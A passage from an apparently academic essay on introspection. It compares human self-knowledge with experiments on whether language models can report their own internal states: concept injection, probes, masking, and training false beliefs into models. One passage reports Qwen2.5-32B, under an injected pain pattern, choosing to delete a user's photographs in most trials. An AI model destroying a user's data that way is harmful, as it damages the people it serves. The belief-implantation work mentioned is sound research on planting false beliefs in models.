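An animal can make a report of this kind only if it can detect the difference between remembering and not remembering. People detect the same difference when they say that a teacher's name escapes them. But Marcus's man recalls a happy childhood and doesn't feel that anything is missing, so he would have no reason to decline the question even if he could.

The psychologist Emily Pronin uses the term "introspection illusion" for people's tendency to think they have direct insight into the origins of their thoughts and feelings while distrusting the same claims from other people. In experiments, people rated others' introspections as unreliable even after reading detailed accounts of them. They judged themselves mainly by their own introspections and gave less weight to their behavior. The illusion may explain why someone thinks he is less biased than his colleagues,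 because he finds no bias in his own thoughts but judges his colleagues by what they do.

Morris and colleagues found more direct evidence that a feeling of insight is a poor guide to accuracy. Participants filled in questionnaires about how much they reflected on themselves and how well they understood themselves. Their answers didn't predict how accurately they reported their choices, and neither did their reasoning ability or their experience of renting homes or watching films.

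### Which self-reports do best

The researchers measured accuracy in different ways, so we can rank kinds of self-report only roughly. The table lists them from best to worst supported.

| What the person reports | How well people do |
|---|---|
| Considerations they weighed in a recent choice | Well, and better than observers (Morris and colleagues) |
| How anxious they generally are | Better than friends on average, but repressors are an exception (Vazire; Weinberger) |
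| Whether they remember or perceived something correctly | Usually better than chance, with large differences between people (Fleming) |
| Their gut reactions to social groups | Moderately well if they attend to them, partly by inference (Hahn; Morris and Kurdi) |
| Desirable traits, such as intelligence | Worse than friends (Vazire) |
| An opinion or choice that they have since changed, or that someone has falsified | Often badly (Bem and McConnell; Hall and colleagues) |
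| Influences that don't seem like reasons, such as position | Very badly, and no better than observers (Nisbett and Wilson) |

The table omits simple reports of present belief, such as "I believe the bridge is closed", because these experiments didn't test them. They probably belong near the top, since people who can report how much weight they gave to a kitchen can presumably report that they believe the kitchen is small. The table also omits repressed beliefs, because none of these studies identified anyone who held one.

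## Experiments on language models' reports of their internal states

Researchers can use language models to approximate an experiment that psychologists can't run on people: giving someone a repressed belief, asking about it, then removing it and asking again. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. As it processes text, each of its layers (large models have dozens) passes long lists of numbers, called activations, to the next. Researchers with access to the model can record these activations and change some of them without changing the text. They can then test directly whether the model's report of its state depends causally on those activations, by seeing if the report changes too. They can also ask the same question thousands of times, because the model keeps no memory of earlier attempts.

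### Internal states and beliefs

Not every internal state of a model is a belief. Activations that represent bread don't represent anything as true, any more than the word "bread" does on its own. Both accounts of belief require more, such as an influence on the model's conclusions and choices. Many of the states that help a model produce text probably don't meet these requirements, and are closer to a speaker's subdoxastic grasp of grammar. If a model correctly reports that someone has activated "bread", this shows that it has some access to one kind of state, but it may have no such access to its beliefs, if it has any.

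### Concept injection

Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, tested several of the company's Claude models with a method called concept injection. The steps for the concept of bread would be:

1. Record the model's activations just before it answers "Tell me about bread", and do the same for many other words.
2. Subtract the average for the other words. This leaves a pattern that roughly represents bread.
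3. Tell the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into it, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
4. Add the pattern to the activations at one layer while the model reads the question and answers.
5. Run the same conversation without the pattern, to see how often the model reports a thought that nobody injected.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. At the most effective layer and strength, Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials with an injection. The publicly released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without one. A "yes" from Opus 4.1 was therefore good evidence of an injection, but a "no" was poor evidence that there had been none. If half of all trials had an injection and the model answered "no" in the 80% of those that it missed, about 44% of its "no" answers would be wrong.

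Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model said it had detected something before it mentioned the concept. Otherwise it might simply have noticed, as any reader could, that its answer kept returning to bread. This rule reflects one of four criteria that he thinks a model's description of its internal state must meet to show introspective awareness:

- **Accuracy.** The description is true.
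- **Grounding.** It depends causally on the state it describes.
- **Internality.** This dependence doesn't run through text the model has already written.
- **Metacognitive representation.** The model registers that it is in the state before it reports it.

The last criterion excludes a model that begins "I am thinking about" and then says "love" only because researchers have stimulated that word. Lindsey didn't test this criterion directly. He asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought, since injecting the pattern for "bread", for example, shouldn't in itself make the answer "yes" more likely. Injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so they don't seem to make it more agreeable in general.

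Some failures look like the conflicts between words and conduct that make people's beliefs hard to judge. After an injection of the concept "ocean", one answer read, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." An observer could guess the concept from that denial. Lindsey allows that even in such a case the model might have detected the injection, but some other tendency, such as an impulse to refuse, kept it from reporting it.

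The model's success also depended heavily on hints in the question. When he asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected concept.

In another experiment, he inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's side of a conversation, where it made no sense, and the model called it an accident. When he also injected the pattern for bread into the activations before that word, the model called it intentional. The model apparently relied on a trace of its earlier activations to judge whether the word was intentional. The injection had falsified that trace, much as researchers had altered the survey forms in the choice-blindness experiments.

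### Whether causal dependence is enough

Researchers disagree about whether a report that meets the first two criteria but not the third is introspective. The disagreement began over a model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* describes how Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, running at a low temperature, estimated from the consistency of its recent answers that its temperature was low. Comşa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection. The report was accurate, and it depended causally on the temperature, because the temperature affected the text and the text affected the report.

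They don't count every plausible report as introspection. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a poem about elephants, and its description of its creative process included reading the poem aloud several times. It can't read aloud, and they think it was imitating human writers' accounts of their own process.

Song and colleagues object that anyone could estimate the temperature from the same text. They also tested the accuracy of the estimates, using GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and then estimated its own temperature. The estimates were nearly always high after a request for a "crazy" sentence and low after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting.

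A second study compared each model's judgement of its own temperature with the judgements other models made from the same sentence and instructions. The models judged their own temperatures no better than chance, and no better than the other models did. This is good evidence against privileged access to temperature in these four models, although a model might have privileged access to something else.

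The results don't settle whether causal dependence is enough for introspection, because Comşa and Shanahan don't require privileged access. They point out that their definition fits accounts, such as Carruthers's, on which people understand themselves by applying their theory of other minds to themselves. If the father with the locked drawer works out from his own behaviour that he believes his son steals, his report could be introspective by their definition, but not by Song and colleagues', since his wife could work it out in the same way. Song and colleagues' stricter definition matters most to someone who hopes to learn from a report what they couldn't learn by observing behaviour.

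### Noticing a change and guessing what it is

Detecting an injection and naming the concept may be separate abilities. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested two larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 4% to 54% of its usable answers, but it named the right concept in at most 14%. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

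When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" about 75% of the time. If it had partial information about the concept, we would expect its wrong guesses to be related to the right answer, such as "toast" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald found no such relation. The wrong guesses tended to name common, concrete and pleasant things.

Two interventions affected a model's ability to name the injected concept more than its ability to detect the injection. Placing the concept word earlier in the conversation raised Qwen's rate of correct naming at one layer from 6% to 24%, while its detection rate never rose by more than about 11 percentage points. Stopping the injection before the model answered left detection almost unchanged but, for injections at later layers, made the model mention the concept much less. Correct names also came later in the answer than wrong ones. The wrong answer "apple"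 typically appeared after about 12 words, whereas the right concept could take more than 40.

They conclude that the models detect *that* something is unusual through an internal mechanism and work out *what* it is by other means, helped by the injection, which keeps pushing the models towards the topic, and they compare this with human confabulation. The woman in Krickel's example, who can't identify what she feels and explains it to suit herself, is in a similar position.

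Some of the detections may be side effects of the injection. At many layers, Qwen was just as likely to say that *another* model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself. At one of the settings where it did distinguish itself from the other model, it still claimed in 29% of answers to feel as though it had hands, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said "yes" more often than that when asked about its own injected thoughts, so the effect seems real but smaller than the raw detection rates suggest.

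### When the question changes the state

Gertler's objection to the transparency method was that considering a question can create the belief a person then reports. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) found a comparable problem in eight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters (numbers set during training). Each model took part in 100 conversations. After each of its turns, the researchers asked it to rate, for instance, how happy it was from 0 to 9. They also trained a probe, a simple statistical tool that estimates a state from a model's activations, for each of four states: wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity.

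Asking for a rating shifted the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the same point in the conversation when the user kept talking instead. A question about the length of the previous answer shifted it just as much, so the effect wasn't specific to questions about feelings.

The models' ratings matched their internal state after the question better than their state before it. Where the ratings and the probe's readings were positively related, readings taken after the question explained about 14% of the variation in the ratings, compared with only 2% for readings taken before it. Over a conversation, the models' ratings of their own wellbeing rose on average while the probe's readings fell.

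The ratings nevertheless depended causally on the states. When the researchers shifted a model's activations along a probe's direction, the corresponding rating changed as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. But a rating was more closely related to its own probe than to the other three in only 9 of the 32. A model's answer about happiness might therefore reflect its interest as much as its happiness.

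The probes could also be wrong, although they passed two checks that didn't involve the ratings. A mood is also probably easier to disturb than a belief. Asking someone whether they believe that Paris is the capital of France is unlikely to change what they believe.

### Signals that fade before the answer

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, report a result much closer to masking. They injected one of nine concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the opening of a conversation, then stopped the injection and asked the model whether one had occurred. The probability of a "yes" answer was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one, so the model's answers gave almost no sign that it had detected anything.

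The researchers next used a technique called the logit lens, which shows what a model would output if it stopped at an earlier layer. After an injection, "yes" became very likely at around layers 58 to 62 of the model's 64, but the signal dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald found similar signals in trials where their models answered "no". In the middle layers, the odds of "yes" were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection. For ordinary questions whose answer is "no", an injection lowered the odds of "yes".

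Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added to the prompt a document explaining how the model might access its earlier activations, along with a summary of Lindsey's findings. The probability of "yes" after an injection rose to 39.9%, while the false-alarm rate rose only to 0.8%. The document didn't reveal whether anyone had injected a concept in that conversation, so the improvement resembles a masked belief returning without new evidence once an obstacle is gone.

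However, it is unclear what the obstacle was. When asked more vaguely whether some concept seemed especially salient, the model did fairly well without any document, and it did best, with 84% accuracy, after meaningless filler text as long as the document. In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document reduced accuracy from 75% to 38%, which is worse than guessing. Injections also shifted Qwen's answers to questions it often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 percentage points. In some conditions, then, an injection may partly just make an uncertain model more likely to say "yes".

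*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* looks for the parts of a model that control whether it reports an injection. The researchers injected a concept at one of ten places in a text and asked Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B to name the place or answer "none". The models named the right place in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for random guessing among the ten places. A small group of attention heads (components that move information from one part of a text to another), called "gate heads", influenced whether a model reported any place. One or two other attention heads, called "router heads", helped determine which place it reported.

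When the researchers reset the gate heads to their values from a run without an injection, the models often answered "none" even if the router heads still carried the location. This is masking in a fairly strict sense, since the information remains but something stops the model from reporting it. But the researchers imposed this block themselves, so their experiment shows only that gate heads *can* suppress a report. Most ordinary failures may have another cause.

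Researchers can also look for masking by pushing a model towards "yes" and seeing what it then reports. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) describes an experiment with vision-language models, which process images as well as text. The researchers measured how activations differed between trials in which a model admitted to an injected thought and trials in which it denied one. They then added that difference to the activations in trials with new concepts. With one prompt, this restored correct reports, so the content must already have been available. With a prompt adapted from Lindsey's, the models said "yes" more often but didn't get better at naming the concept.

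The second result is a reason to be careful about pressing people for admissions. Martin's therapist could likewise have persuaded him to say "yes, something happened" without giving him access to any memory. A returning report is good evidence of masking only if it contains correct details that the questioner didn't supply.

### A pain pattern that changes what models do

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) studies a state that affects a model's choices as well as its words. Other researchers had found a pattern of activations that distinguishes descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and painless bodily sensations. Ferrara added this pattern to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B while the models worked on neutral tasks. He then asked them whether anything had changed, and the possible answers were pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push and "nothing".

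Qwen2.5-32B never named pain in 2,880 trials with injected patterns. The two smaller models reported almost nothing beyond what they could have inferred from their own altered answers. Keeping the pattern active while the models answered made little difference. At about the strength the earlier researchers used, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of trials.

The pattern did affect behaviour. Given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials with the pain pattern, compared with 16% to 29% with a sadness pattern. A model with no injected pattern could also recognise the injected emotions in the altered answers. An outside reader could therefore learn more from the answers than the altered model reported, as the friends of Marcus's man might learn more about him from his behaviour than he could tell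 them.

We should be cautious about calling the state pain. When the models completed the phrase "I feel", the pattern led them to write words such as "guilty" and "worthless", but none of the 160 completions contained a word for physical pain. "Self-reproach" might be a better label, and a model in that state would be right not to choose "pain" from the list.

Two further results from Ferrara suggest that the models had the information but didn't report it. A probe could distinguish the pain pattern from the sadness pattern with 98% to 100% accuracy just before the model answered. After some training on examples, the two smaller models reported the injected state correctly every time on new tasks.

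In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered OLMo 3 32B's activations for one of nine sentences, then compared how often a probe and the model itself could identify the sentence at different stages of training. Early in training, the probe was right 98% of the time while the model was guessing. By the last stage they examined, the probe was right 99% of the time and the model 90%. The early result is weaker evidence of an inaccessible belief than it seems, because the probe was right 37% of the time, compared with 11% by chance, even before training, when the model's parameters were random and it couldn't have known anything. A probe can therefore find traces of a change that the model has never learned to use.

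The model's success also depended heavily on which layer the researchers changed. When they altered a later layer instead of the first, the fully trained model found the sentence only 38% of the time. So a failure at one layer is poor evidence that a model has no access to its internal states at all.

These results also complicate the question of privileged access, because a very simple probe that needs little computation outperformed the model. But Song and colleagues exclude outsiders with special knowledge of the situation, and this may rule out the probe, which had learned from 288 labelled examples.

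Ferrara's second result raises the question of whether the models are more like Marcus's surgeon, who lacks only nurses, or Leite's student, who hasn't taken logic. The explanatory document in *Latent Introspection* didn't change the model's parameters, so the model must already have been able to detect the injection, like the surgeon. Ferrara's training taught the models to connect a state with a report, much as a course teaches logic. The result shows that they could learn to report the state, but not whether they could already do so before training.

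### Learning to report a preference

A model can act on a preference well before it can describe it. Atkinson and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to choose products for fictional characters with randomly generated preferences. For example, one character might care a lot about a washing machine's noise and very little about its price. The training examples included the characters' choices but never stated the preferences behind them.

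After 1,000 training steps, the preferences revealed by the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended ones, but its reported preferences correlated at only about 0.25 with the revealed ones. After 3,000 steps, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

Qwen3-14B normally failed to report its preferences accurately, but it did much better when the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. The researchers think that reports improved because the preferences came to be stored in earlier layers, where the parts of the model that put things into words could use them. If they are right, the less accurate models stored their preferences where those parts couldn't use them, and weren't suppressing them. That would make those models a better parallel for beliefs that were never accessible than for masked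 ones.

The accuracy of a model's report doesn't show that the report depends on the preference it describes. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses a similar experiment in which models learned to report random preferences, and their reports correlated with those preferences at about 0.75. Because the preferences were random, the models couldn't have guessed them from common sense. But training might have given them a stored fact, such as "I care about noise", alongside the preference. Besides privileged access, the paper therefore requires an introspecting model to process its own state as an object, rather than retrieve a description of it.

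Training can also make this problem worse. According to *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), ordinary training on correct reports produces models whose reports are not caused by the state they describe. The problem is smaller when researchers alter the state during training and count a report as correct only if it reflects the change.

In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) suggests starting with states that researchers can check exactly, which avoids the criterion problem. Some models send each word to a few of many specialised sub-networks, and researchers can look up which sub-network ranked highest. In Qwen3.6-35B, a random guess would be right one time in 256. Geiping finds that models can learn to report such facts about themselves. But the choice of sub-network isn't a belief, and whether learning to report it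 makes a model better at reporting beliefs is a separate question.

### Training in a belief

Researchers can also train a model to treat a false claim as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama 3.3 70B in *Believe It or Not*. For each of 24 claims, such as "cakes are usually baked at 450°F", they generated tens of thousands of documents that took the claim for granted and trained a copy of the model on them. They then tested whether the model used the claim in other tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, whether it stuck to the claim when challenged, and whether its activations resembled those for claims it had learned normally.

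For plausible claims, the training often passed all three tests. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer according to what it "actually" believed. This only slightly reduced how often it gave the false answer. When they put the claim in the model's instructions instead of training the model on it, the model used the claim in tasks but often abandoned it under pressure.

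Training models on implausible claims gave mixed results. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it. Marley-Payne might say that the model believes the law for the purpose of solving problems but not for the purpose of criticising texts. Schwitzgebel might call this a case of in-between belief.

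The criterion problem also applies to beliefs trained into a model. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers have to check whether such a belief took hold by the same methods they would use for any other belief. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports an attempt to avoid separate training for each claim by teaching a model to treat any claim marked as a fact in its instructions as something it had learned. This worked nearly as well as separate training on some tests but fell short on others.

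In these experiments, models mostly answered questions about the world, such as the right temperature for baking a cake. A model that answers "450°F" is following the transparency method, and its answer reflects the trained-in belief if it has one. A closer test for repression, which none of these three studies ran, would be to train a belief into a model, reversibly block its expression, and ask about the belief before and after lifting the block.

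### Where the parallel with repression fails

No study described here found that a model fails to report a state because reporting it would be painful, as thinking about his childhood is for Marcus's man. The results for different concepts give this idea little support. In the setting where Pearson-Vogel and colleagues recovered the most information from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, they could identify "death" 89% of the time but never "cats" or "bread". If the model were avoiding painful reports, we would expect "death" to be identified less often than the other two.

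Ferrara's results are less clear-cut. When he tried other ways of asking, joy and calm left slight traces in the models' answers, while pain and sadness left none beyond what the altered text revealed. Anger and fear, which are also unpleasant, left traces in some conditions, so the pattern doesn't clearly show avoidance. Qwen models still didn't name pain after he removed their trained tendency to deny having feelings. To show that a model avoids a state because it is painful, researchers would need evidence that reporting it has some bad effect on the model and that not reporting it brings relief.

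Training offers a simpler explanation for many of the denials. According to Ferrara, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces detection to a circuit that produces "no" by default unless signs of an injection suppress it. The circuit emerges when developers train a model on people's preferences between answers. Such a "no" may be more like a habitual "fine, thanks" than the answer of someone who can't bear to think about how they feel.

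The states also have different histories. The man Marcus describes was once painfully aware of his belief and repressed it over years, whereas researchers injected a state into the models moments before questioning them. He denies a claim about his own childhood, while the models usually deny that a researcher has interfered with them, and they would have little reason to expect such interference.

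Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closest to deliberate suppression. He told Claude models to write a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or while *not* thinking about it. The word was represented less strongly in their activations when he told them not to think about it, but still more strongly than when he didn't mention it. People can also have difficulty when they try not to think of something. But the models were following an instruction, like the participants in the think/no-think experiments, and Lindsey didn't test whether they were later less able to report the word.
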